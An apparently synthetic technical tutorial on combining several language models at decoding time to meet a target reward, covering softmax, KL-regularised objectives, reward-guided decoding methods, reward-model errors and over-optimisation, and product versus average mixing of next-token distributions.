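# Combining several language models at decoding time to meet a target preference

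## How a language model writes and what a target preference is

Decoding is the step that turns a language model's predictions into text. Combining models at decoding time means using several models to write one answer without changing their parameters. People usually do this to get something that none of the models offers alone, such as chemistry answers that are correct and that a twelve-year-old can follow. They could instead retrain a model, but that means updating billions of parameters for each new preference. Combining models at decoding time changes only how each next piece of text is chosen.

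### One token at a time

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. In their example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". These probabilities form a next-token distribution, which in a real model covers tens of thousands of tokens or more. The decoding program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this until it picks a special end-of-sequence token.

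The network produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because softmax uses an exponential, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability by about 2.72 relative to every other token's. For the same reason, adding the logits of two models gives the product of their distributions, after rescaling, and some methods for combining models do little more than this.

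What the program does with the distribution is a separate decision. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws at random, so "all" comes up in about 44 runs out of 100. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the usual adjustments:

- Temperature divides the logits before softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it.
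- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold such as 0.9. In the example that drops "that" and keeps the other three, which the program then scales back up to a total of one.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The example continues with "all" in 44 runs out of 100, and in 77% of those runs with "the", so "all the" turns up in about 34 (0.44 × 0.77 = 0.34). For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, with π standing for the model:

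$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Long responses therefore all have tiny probabilities. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of less than one in a billion, which is why software adds log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can also miss the most probable response. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while another token has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a response with probability 0.30, although the second token leads to a response with probability 0.36.

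### From a preference to a reward

Steering decoding towards a preference requires a function that takes a prompt and a complete response and returns a number, higher for better responses. This function is called the target reward. In *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), it can be based on almost anything, including a user's personal taste, a rule, labels from a dataset or a published scoring model. A rule like "no more than a hundred words" is trivial to compute, but to score qualities like helpfulness, developers train a reward model on human judgements.

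The usual recipe starts from comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expertly written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, then supposes that each response has a hidden score r and that the chance of a judge preferring the first to the second depends only on the gap:

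$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that scores 1 point higher is preferred with 73% probability, and one that scores 2 points higher with 88%. Training adjusts a scoring network, or reward model, so that the differences between its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The network is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts the internal state at the last token into one number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 33,000 prompts, with annotators ranking four to nine responses to each.

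Only the gaps between scores count, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. More important for what follows, a reward model is an estimate, reliable at best on text resembling what the annotators compared.

### Reward against distance from the reference model

That is why nobody sensible maximises the reward alone. A decoder that does so can drift, as *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns, towards unnatural text that the original model would hardly ever write and that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from a reference model, the model from which tuning started:

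$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the responses that π writes. The KL divergence is zero when π and the reference agree, and it grows as π more often writes responses that are improbable under the reference. The number β is the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the model where the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

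The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

To get π\*, the reference probability of each response is multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that rewrites the objective for any model q as β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had versions of it by 2007, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

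Take the question "Why does vinegar clean a kettle?" and pretend that only three responses exist.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Solution, β = 2 | Solution, β = 1 | Solution, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vinegar cleans kettles." | 0.6 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| "The scale dissolves." | 0.3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "Vinegar is an acid and dissolves the chalky scale." | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

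At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the weights are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing them by their sum, 2.15, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.064, and subtracting the divergence of 0.297 leaves about 0.77. Always giving the third response would raise the reward to 2, but the divergence would be the logarithm of 1/0.1, or 2.30. The net result would be −0.30, which is worse than the 0.5 from leaving the reference model unchanged.

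A lower β shifts probability toward the response with the highest reward, but a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

The solution is hard to compute directly because Z sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses of twenty tokens, too many to list. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this sum by solving the formula for the reward. If a tuned model solves the problem, the reward for a response equals β times the logarithm of the response's probability under that model divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two responses.

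### The value of a token

Decoding picks tokens, while the target reward scores responses. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, make the mismatch explicit by setting the reward of every token to zero until the end-of-sequence token, which collects the whole amount. To choose among tokens before then, one needs a forecast. The value of a token z after the text s is the reward expected at the end if this token comes now and a given model π writes the rest:

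$$Q^{\pi}(s, z) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, z)}\left[r([s, z], \tau)\right]$$

Here τ is the remainder of the response. The direct way to estimate the value is to have the model finish the text ten times and average the scores of the results. These completions are called rollouts. Scoring the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model cannot replace them, because the comparisons train the model's score only at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) proposes training reward models so that the score of a partial response equals the expected final reward.

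Under this definition, a token's value depends on which model writes the rest of the response. In the kettle example, treating each word as a token, the first token is either "Vinegar" or "The". "Vinegar" opens both the worst response and the best one. If the reference model writes the rest, it reaches the best one only one time in seven, so the value of "Vinegar" is 2/7, or 0.29, against 1 for "The". The value of "Vinegar" rises to 1.10 if the β = 1 solution writes the rest, and to 2 if a perfect writer does. The target reward is the same in all three cases, but "The" has the higher value only when the reference model writes the rest. The reward of a finished response therefore does not directly determine which token a decoder should write next.

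One can still ask what the exact solution implies for the next token. Adding up the solution's probabilities over all responses that share a beginning gives

$$\pi^*(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s, z)}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r([s,z],\tau)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The second factor is a lookahead term that covers every continuation. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) proves a more general version with the same kind of term. In the example, this factor lowers the probability of "Vinegar" from 0.70 to 0.62, even though the best response starts with that word, because most of what the reference model writes after it gets no reward.

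Much work on decoding uses a simpler rule that applies the reward-and-penalty trade-off to one token at a time. It multiplies the token's reference probability by exp(Q\*/α) and rescales the result, where α is the penalty per token and Q\* is the value when the best possible writer finishes the text. With α = 1, this rule gives "Vinegar" 0.86. The two formulas look alike but disagree because the simpler one penalizes departing from the reference at the present token and assumes no penalty for later departures. It also needs Q\*, and computing Q\* requires responses from a model that is already optimal for the target reward, which the builder does not have.

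### Several models and a new target

Several models are often available, each tuned to its own reward. Lambert reports that the developers of Kimi K3 trained nine specialist models, and those of DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra more than ten each, before each developer combined its specialists into one model by further training. Outside the labs, anyone can download models tuned for chat, code or a branch of science. Suppose a user has a new target reward that matches none of the rewards these models were tuned to.

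Chakraborty and colleagues note in *Collab* that the rewards behind the existing models are hidden, because they are proprietary or implicit in training data. The builder can run the models, read their next-token distributions, and score finished text with the target reward, but can't look up which model's reward is closest to the target. The backwards formula above can partly recover a model's reward, but only if the builder also has the right reference model, and only to the extent that training reached the optimum. The task is to generate a response that scores well on the target reward and stays reasonably close to a reference model, without changing any model's parameters.

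The crudest approach lets each model write a full answer and keeps the best. If the chemistry model's answer is right but unreadable and the chat model's is readable but wrong, the better of the two is still a poor answer. Working inside the answer, token by token, leaves three options:

- Mixing merges the models' next-token distributions into one and picks the token from that, by a weighted average in *To Intervene or Not* (2026) or by multiplying weighted powers of the probabilities (product mixing).
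- Switching lets exactly one model supply each token, for example the model whose proposal has the highest estimated value.
- Correcting picks one model and adds the logits of a further trained component to that model's own, as Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, do.

If a chemistry model and a chat model answer the kettle question together by switching, the chat model might write "The white crust is", the chemistry model "calcium carbonate, which acetic acid dissolves", and the chat model again "so it rinses away". Under mixing with equal weights, if the chemistry model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the chat model gives it 0.1, its combined probability is 0.35. Correcting matters when the chosen model makes a mistake. If the chemistry model favours "sodium" after "The white crust is", the added logits can make "calcium" more likely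 than "sodium".

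## Deciding whether one model guided by one reward model is enough

Before combining several models, a builder should check whether one is enough. Reward-guided decoding uses one reward model to steer one language model's choice of tokens, so there is less to run and debug. It tends to work on text similar to the reward model's training data. On unfamiliar tasks it can fail for three reasons, and adding a second model removes only some of them.

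### The decoding loop

For each token, the program goes through four steps:

1. It takes the model's next-token distribution and keeps the k most probable tokens as candidates. Ten is a common choice.
2. It estimates the value of each candidate.
3. It multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(value/α), where α is again the penalty per token, and rescales the results.
4. It picks a token, either at random from the new probabilities or by taking the largest, and adds it to the text.

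Suppose the text so far is "The white crust is", k is 3 and α is 0.5.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Estimated value | Multiplier | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dirt" | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| "salt" | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| "calcium" | 0.05 | 1.7 | 30 | 0.49 |

The model would have written "calcium" one time in twenty, and now writes it about half the time. The result depends heavily on the estimated values, and the main methods differ mostly in where they get those values.

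### Where the values come from

In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) took the shortcut of scoring unfinished text with an ordinary reward model. They added w times the reward model's score to the language model's score for each candidate, so w plays the role of 1/α. They tested this on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, k = 10 and w = 1.5. The average reward rose by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The same reward model both steered and scored the text, so the gain shows that the steering worked but is weak evidence that people would prefer the answers. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer as good or better in 64.33% of comparisons, but this measure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also pass 50%.

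A few months earlier, in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) had instead forecast the score of the finished response. They had the untuned model write many responses, scored them, and trained a separate scorer to predict the final score from any partial response. The scorer's output estimates the value of a token when the untuned model writes the rest.

They also applied the scorer to blocks of text. The program samples K continuations of, say, 32 tokens each, keeps the one with the highest forecast and continues from there. When each block is a whole response, this becomes best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-N needs no forecast, and it is hard to beat. When the target was longer replies, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as best-of-50.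 When the target was helpfulness and harmlessness, block-by-block steering helped a lot and token-by-token steering only a little, but neither matched best-of-N.

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty et al.) changes the model that completes the response, which is enough to raise the value of "Vinegar" in the kettle example. After each candidate token, an already tuned model finishes the text, and the method scores the result with the target reward. This takes a lot of compute, since a 128-token response with ten candidates per step requires 1,280 rollouts.

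If the available model was tuned to a different reward, the program corrects for the mismatch by weighting each rollout according to how much more often a model tuned to the target would have written it. This ratio is proportional to exp((target reward − original reward)/β). To test the correction, Chakraborty and colleagues altered the last layer of a reward model to create a target that no existing model had been tuned to. The corrected version had the highest average reward, while a version that ignored the mismatch did poorly.

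In 2024 they reported up to 1.45 times the average reward of Controlled Decoding. That comparison is weaker than it sounds. According to a footnote, the original code was unavailable, so they ran an approximate version without training an adapter module, presumably the part that learns the forecasts. The ratio also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 10 to both rewards would turn 1.45 to 1 into 11.45 to 11, a gain of 4%.

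Later work has made the tuned model look less necessary. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) defines the value as β times the logarithm of the lookahead term in the exact solution. This value needs rollouts only from the untuned model. PITA learns its forecasts directly from comparisons between responses, without a reward model. On tasks including school maths and sentiment, it did about as well as a method given the true reward, and better than the same method given a learned reward. Bobbili and colleagues did not compare it with Transfer Q.

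Choosing block by block also worked well in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which pursues several rewards at once and measures the lowest of them. Choosing among four 16-token blocks at a time gave a better result than choosing among sixteen whole responses. ARGS and best-of-N have become baselines, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026). *Collab* uses the same kind of value as Transfer Q to choose among several models.

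### When the reward model is wrong

All of these methods need a reliable way to judge the finished text, and reward models often fail to provide one on unfamiliar material. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, matched for correctness and length, that human annotators had ranked. Four ordinary reward models, which output a single score, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. (Two of the four have almost identical English scores in each genre, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one set out only raises the average to 53.5%.) Of three other reward models that wrote out their reasoning before scoring, one reached 81.8% in English, while the other two stayed between 50% and 63%.

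Reward models are similarly weak in law. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), general-purpose language models acting as judges beat most specially trained reward models, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored nearly 87 points. The paper attributes this to a scarcity of good legal preference data and to general preferences hardly transferring to law. However, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that adding legal comparisons did not consistently help, partly because the preferred and rejected answers differed in length and the models learned from that difference.

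*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the older RewardBench. Unfamiliar prompts may explain some of the drop, but the new test is also harder because it has four answers to choose from instead of two. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time would, if its errors were independent, pick the right answer out of four only 73% of the time. The scores by subject are more informative than the overall drop. The best reward model got 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The benchmark is relevant to decoding because, across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers that best-of-16 sampling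 returned.

A scorer seems to lose more accuracy on unfamiliar tasks than on outputs from unfamiliar models. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a scorer to tell successful runs of AI agents from failed ones. On runs from models missing from its training data, it ranked a success above a failure up to 83.5% of the time on average, close to the 86% for familiar models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it did no better than a network without that training.

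Even occasional errors in a reward model can do harm because they don't average out. A program that looks for the highest score also finds the responses that the reward model overrates most. Suppose a reward model is right about 95% of a model's responses and badly wrong about the 5% that it scores highest. A single sample is bad 5% of the time. Best-of-14 returns a bad response about half the time (1 − 0.95^14 = 0.51), and best-of-50 does so 92% of the time. Researchers call this problem reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

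Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) created nearly this situation in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and made a faulty reward that matched the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a worse response. As N grew, the true reward of the chosen response rose and then fell. Even with only the top 5% corrupted, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

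The second experiment was closer to practice. One established reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data for much smaller reward models. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. The small models then chose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true score again peaked and fell while the small model's score kept rising.

Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but that name overstates the result, because the theorem also allows the true reward to improve steadily. Having at most one turning point makes the best optimisation strength easier to find for anyone with some trusted scores to calibrate against.

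Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show what the peak depends on. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the reward that best-of-N loses against an ideal writer by

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here ε is the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on the model's own responses. C is a coverage coefficient, which is larger when the model is less likely to write what the ideal writer would. If the ideal writer always gives one particular response, C is 1 divided by the model's probability of writing it. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.03 at N = 10, 0.20 at N = 100, 0.33 at N = 1,000 and 1.00 at N = 10,000. More samples help at first because they are more likely to include a good response, but later hurt because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates.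 Huang and colleagues prove that the loss itself can grow like this. They also saw accuracy on school maths problems rise and then fall as N increased. Their alternative to best-of-N limits how strongly a high score can favour a response, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

### When the forecast is wrong

Even if a reward model scores every finished response correctly, the decoder can still choose badly, because it picks tokens before the response is finished. In ARGS, raising the reward weight w first increased the average reward and then reduced it. The same reward model scored the results, so errors in how it scores finished text can't explain the fall. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high w favours short-term reward, which is a real danger when the reward model scores unfinished text. *Transfer Q* gives an example in which ARGS, asked how to convert the number 31 to binary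 in JavaScript, writes a numbered list of unrelated conversions.

Learning to forecast doesn't remove the problem. Mudgal and colleagues tested their scorer on pairs of finished responses, where nothing remains to forecast. It picked the preferred response 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from. They also found that shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and distance from the original model. A likely reason is that shorter blocks make the program rely on more forecasts, each made when less of the text has been written.

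On an unfamiliar task, a forecast can fail even with a perfect reward model. Suppose that after "The white crust is calcium" the untuned model gives the right explanation one time in 1,000, and that a right explanation earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. A forecast based on the plain average is 0.001, which makes "calcium" look useless. With β = 0.1, the formula in *PITA* gives 0.31, because the exponential weights a success about 22,000 times as heavily as a failure. But getting 0.31 requires the exact average over all continuations. If the average is estimated from ten rollouts, 99% of the time none of them will succeed and the estimated value will be 0.

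Rollouts from a tuned model help if the model was tuned for a reward close to the target reward. Otherwise the estimate depends on the correcting weights, which can be extreme. With β = 0.1, a difference of 1 between the target reward and the original reward changes a rollout's weight by a factor of about 22,000, so a single unusual rollout can determine which token comes next.

### When the model lacks the knowledge

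Reweighting can only work with the probabilities that the model supplies. For two tokens with probabilities p₁ and p₂ to become equally likely, their values must differ by

$$v_1 - v_2 = \alpha \log\frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

A token with probability 0.001 becomes as likely as one with probability 0.5 only if its value is higher by α × log 500, or about 6.2 times the penalty α. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and α is 1, this is impossible because the values can differ by at most 1.

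In the example above, "calcium" started at a probability of 0.05. If the model had given it 0.001, the same values would have raised it to only 0.02. Its value is 1.5 higher than that of "dirt", but would need to be 3.1 higher for the two tokens to be equally likely. Lowering α to 0.24 would also make them equally likely, but then every token whose value the scorer overestimates by 1.5 would get the same 500-fold boost. And if k or more tokens rank above "calcium", the program never scores it.

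Choosing among whole responses has the same limit. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, note that if the model writes a good response with probability γ, (1/γ) × log(1/δ) samples are enough to include at least one with probability 1 − δ. A 95% chance takes 10 samples when γ is 0.3 and about 3,000 when γ is 0.001.

Hanneke and colleagues mainly ask when a program can learn to pick the good response from labelled examples, without being given a reward model. They treat each response as either good or bad and assume that the true rule for telling them apart belongs to a known class of rules. The alignment dimension of the class is the length of the longest list of response pairs for which every way of marking one response in each pair as good agrees with some rule in the class. In such a list, labels for some pairs give no information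 about the others. They prove that learning is possible exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. Their procedure learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

The theorem doesn't apply to an unfamiliar task, because it assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. It also assumes that the model has at least a probability γ of writing a good response to practically every prompt, so it doesn't cover a model that lacks the necessary knowledge.

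Reward-model errors also do more harm when the language model lacks knowledge. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that samples from one model and scores the results, there are cases where the loss is at least ¼ × ε × √C, where ε is the reward model's error and C is 100 if the language model writes the ideal response one time in 100. With ε = 0.05, this minimum loss is 0.125 for that model and about 0.40 for one that writes the ideal response one time in 1,000. Reducing the loss further in these cases requires a better reward model or a language model that produces good responses more often, because better decoding can't do it.

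### What extra models can repair

Extra models help most when the original model lacks knowledge that they have. If a chemistry model gives "calcium" a probability of 0.6 where the chat model gives it 0.001, an equal mixture gives it 0.30, and the values need to adjust it only slightly. One stronger model might achieve the same with a simpler setup, so it is worth trying first if the builder has access to one.

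Rollouts from a chemistry model improve the forecasts only partly. The chemistry model will complete the explanation correctly more often than the chat model, so its rollouts show more clearly what "calcium" can lead to. But they estimate the value of "calcium" assuming that the chemistry model writes the rest, so the forecast is wrong again if the chat model takes over two tokens later.

Adding language models does not fix a faulty reward model that still scores the output. It may make the results worse, because the reward model then has more candidates to overrate, some of them from models whose responses it was not trained on. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which randomly replacing some words in the responses cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%. It also reports drops of up to 7% when rewards recovered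 from a tuned model's own probabilities were used to score another model's responses. It helps instead to evaluate the output another way, such as with a strong general-purpose model, new human labels from the target task, or a program that checks the answer.

### Telling the failures apart

The tests below need about a hundred prompts from the target task and a scoring method the builder trusts, such as an answer key, a test suite or expert ratings. Prompts from the reward model's training domain aren't suitable, because good results on held-out data from that domain don't show that the reward model works elsewhere. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates tests on the training domain from tests on other domains for this reason.

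1. Sample 64 responses per prompt and mark them with the trusted judgement. If none of the 64 is good, the model's chance of writing a good one is probably below 5%. Then feed the model a correct answer token by token and list the tokens that it ranks below the top k or gives a probability under about 0.001. Those tokens show where knowledge is missing, and a second model is worth adding if it ranks them high. With expensive human ratings, 16 samples will have to do, and finding none then only puts the chance below about 17%.

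2. Let the reward model choose from the same responses. If good ones are there and it keeps choosing bad ones, the reward model is at fault. Repeating the choice with 4, 16 and 64 responses shows whether over-optimisation has set in, because the reward model's score will go up while the trusted score goes down. In that case the builder should replace the reward model before adding any others.

3. Run token-by-token guided decoding on the same prompts. If best-of-64 returns good responses and guided decoding doesn't, suspect the forecast, since best-of-N doesn't use one. Another sign is that the reward model's own score for the finished text falls as α gets smaller. Longer blocks, more rollouts or a better model to write the rollouts may fix it.

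The builder doesn't need a second model if the first one often produces good responses, the reward model picks them out, and guided decoding does at least as well as best-of-64.

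## Mixing the next-token distributions of several models

If the tests show that a second model is needed, the most direct way to use it is to mix its next-token probabilities with the first model's. The builder can average the probabilities or multiply them, and this choice can change which token ends up with the highest probability. Suppose a chat model and a chemistry model are combined with equal weights to explain the kettle, the text so far is "Vinegar", and only three next tokens are possible.

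| Next token | Chat model | Chemistry model | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "eats" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| "dissolves" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "protonates" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

Product mixing raises each probability to the power of its model's weight, here one half, and multiplies the results. The products are 0.187 for "eats", 0.25 for "dissolves" and 0.187 for "protonates". Dividing each by their sum, 0.624, gives the last column. Product mixing ranks the compromise, "dissolves", first, although neither model does, while averaging ranks it last, behind each specialist's top token.

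Whether the average or the product is better depends on why the models differ. Here they differ in style, and "dissolves" suits both. If they differ because one of them lacks the knowledge, the product can suppress the right token. In the earlier case, the chemistry model gives "calcium" 0.6 and the chat model gives it 0.001. If they give "dirt" 0.05 and 0.5, the average keeps "calcium" slightly ahead, but the product makes "dirt" more than six times as likely as "calcium". If any model gives a token zero probability, so does the product.

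*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the product and the average in one family of rules. The family runs from taking the lowest of the models' probabilities, which gives "dissolves" 0.71 after rescaling, to taking the highest, which gives it 0.15. Each rule produces the distribution closest to the models under a different measure of distance. The product is the q that minimises the weighted sum of KL(q ‖ πᵢ), which is large when q often produces text that is improbable under some model. The average minimises the weighted sum of KL(πᵢ ‖ q), which is large when q rarely produces text that some model often writes. The theory favours the product because the standard tuning objective measures distance from the reference model in the first way.

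### When the product is optimal

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) call product mixing multi-objective decoding (MOD) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. In their setup, several models are each tuned to their own reward Rᵢ, and a user wants to optimize a weighted sum of those rewards.

1. If each model is optimal for its reward, with the same reference model and the same penalty β, then each has the form of the exact solution:

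$$\pi_i(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

2. Raising each model to the power of its weight wᵢ and multiplying gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} = \frac{1}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)\right)$$

3. The weights sum to one, so the reference model's exponent is one. The factor in front does not depend on the response, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

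4. What remains is the reference probability times exp(Σ wᵢRᵢ / β), which is the exact solution for the reward Σ wᵢRᵢ with penalty β.

The builder needs only the tuned models' probabilities to use this result, not the rewards or the reference model. The result depends on several assumptions, which fail in different ways.

- Each model is optimal for its reward. Strictly, every tuned model is optimal for some reward, which its probabilities and the reference model's imply. The product is optimal for the weighted sum of these implied rewards. If training stopped early or exploited a faulty reward model, the mixture pursues what the models learned instead of what their developers intended. (Shi and colleagues also bound the loss when the models are nearly optimal, which belongs with the other guarantees.) The same reasoning covers models that learned from example answers and never had an explicit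 reward.
- The models share a reference model. If they don't, the weighted product of their different reference models takes its place, and the output stays close to a blend that nobody chose or tested.
- They share a penalty. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, equal weights count the first reward five times as heavily as the second. A builder who knows the penalties can correct for this by multiplying each desired weight by that model's penalty and rescaling.
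- The weights sum to one. If they sum to two, the formula squares the reference model's probabilities, which makes already likely text much likelier. Giving the reference model itself the missing weight, here −1, fixes this.
- The target is a weighted sum of the constituents' rewards. If the user wants the lowest of several rewards to be as high as possible, or a quality that none of the models learned, there may be no weights that express it. How to choose weights is a separate problem.

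The penalty also has to be the KL divergence in the usual direction. Shi and colleagues derive formulas for other divergences. With the reverse KL divergence, for example, the combined probability is approximately the harmonic mean of the models' probabilities. Some penalties, such as total variation, have no such formula.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The derivation uses the probabilities of whole responses, but a decoder mixes the models one token at a time, which is not equivalent. Suppose two models both give the first tokens "a" and "b" a probability of 0.5. After "a", the first model gives two possible endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After "b", both models give each of two endings a probability of 0.5.

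| Response | First model | Second model | Product of whole responses | Product token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a", first ending | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| "a", second ending | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| "b", first ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| "b", second ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

Mixing whole responses gives "a" a probability of 0.375, because the models disagree about everything that follows it. Mixing token by token gives "a" 0.5, because at the first token they don't disagree at all. The exact rule for the next token z after the text s is

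$$q(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(z \mid s)^{w_i} \;\times\; \sum_{\tau} \prod_i \pi_i(\tau \mid s, z)^{w_i}$$

where τ runs over all possible continuations. The second factor is 1 when the models give every continuation the same probability, and it shrinks as they diverge. In the example it is 1 for "b" and 0.6 for "a". Token-by-token mixing leaves it out, since nobody can sum over every continuation. The result is a bias towards openings that both models find easy to write but continue differently.

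Chan and colleagues show this bias in one toy case with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They mixed its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who were also authors. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", compared with the product of whole-response probabilities. They then scored the same 200 completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the product of whole-response probabilities and 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

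Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several drafts side by side:

1. Each draft gets its next token from the token-by-token mixture.
2. The program multiplies the draft's weight by the sum that it divided by when rescaling the product. In the vinegar example that sum was 0.624. It is lower when the models disagree more.
3. When the weights become too uneven, the program redraws the set of drafts at random in proportion to their weights, so that it tends to copy the heavy drafts and drop the light ones.

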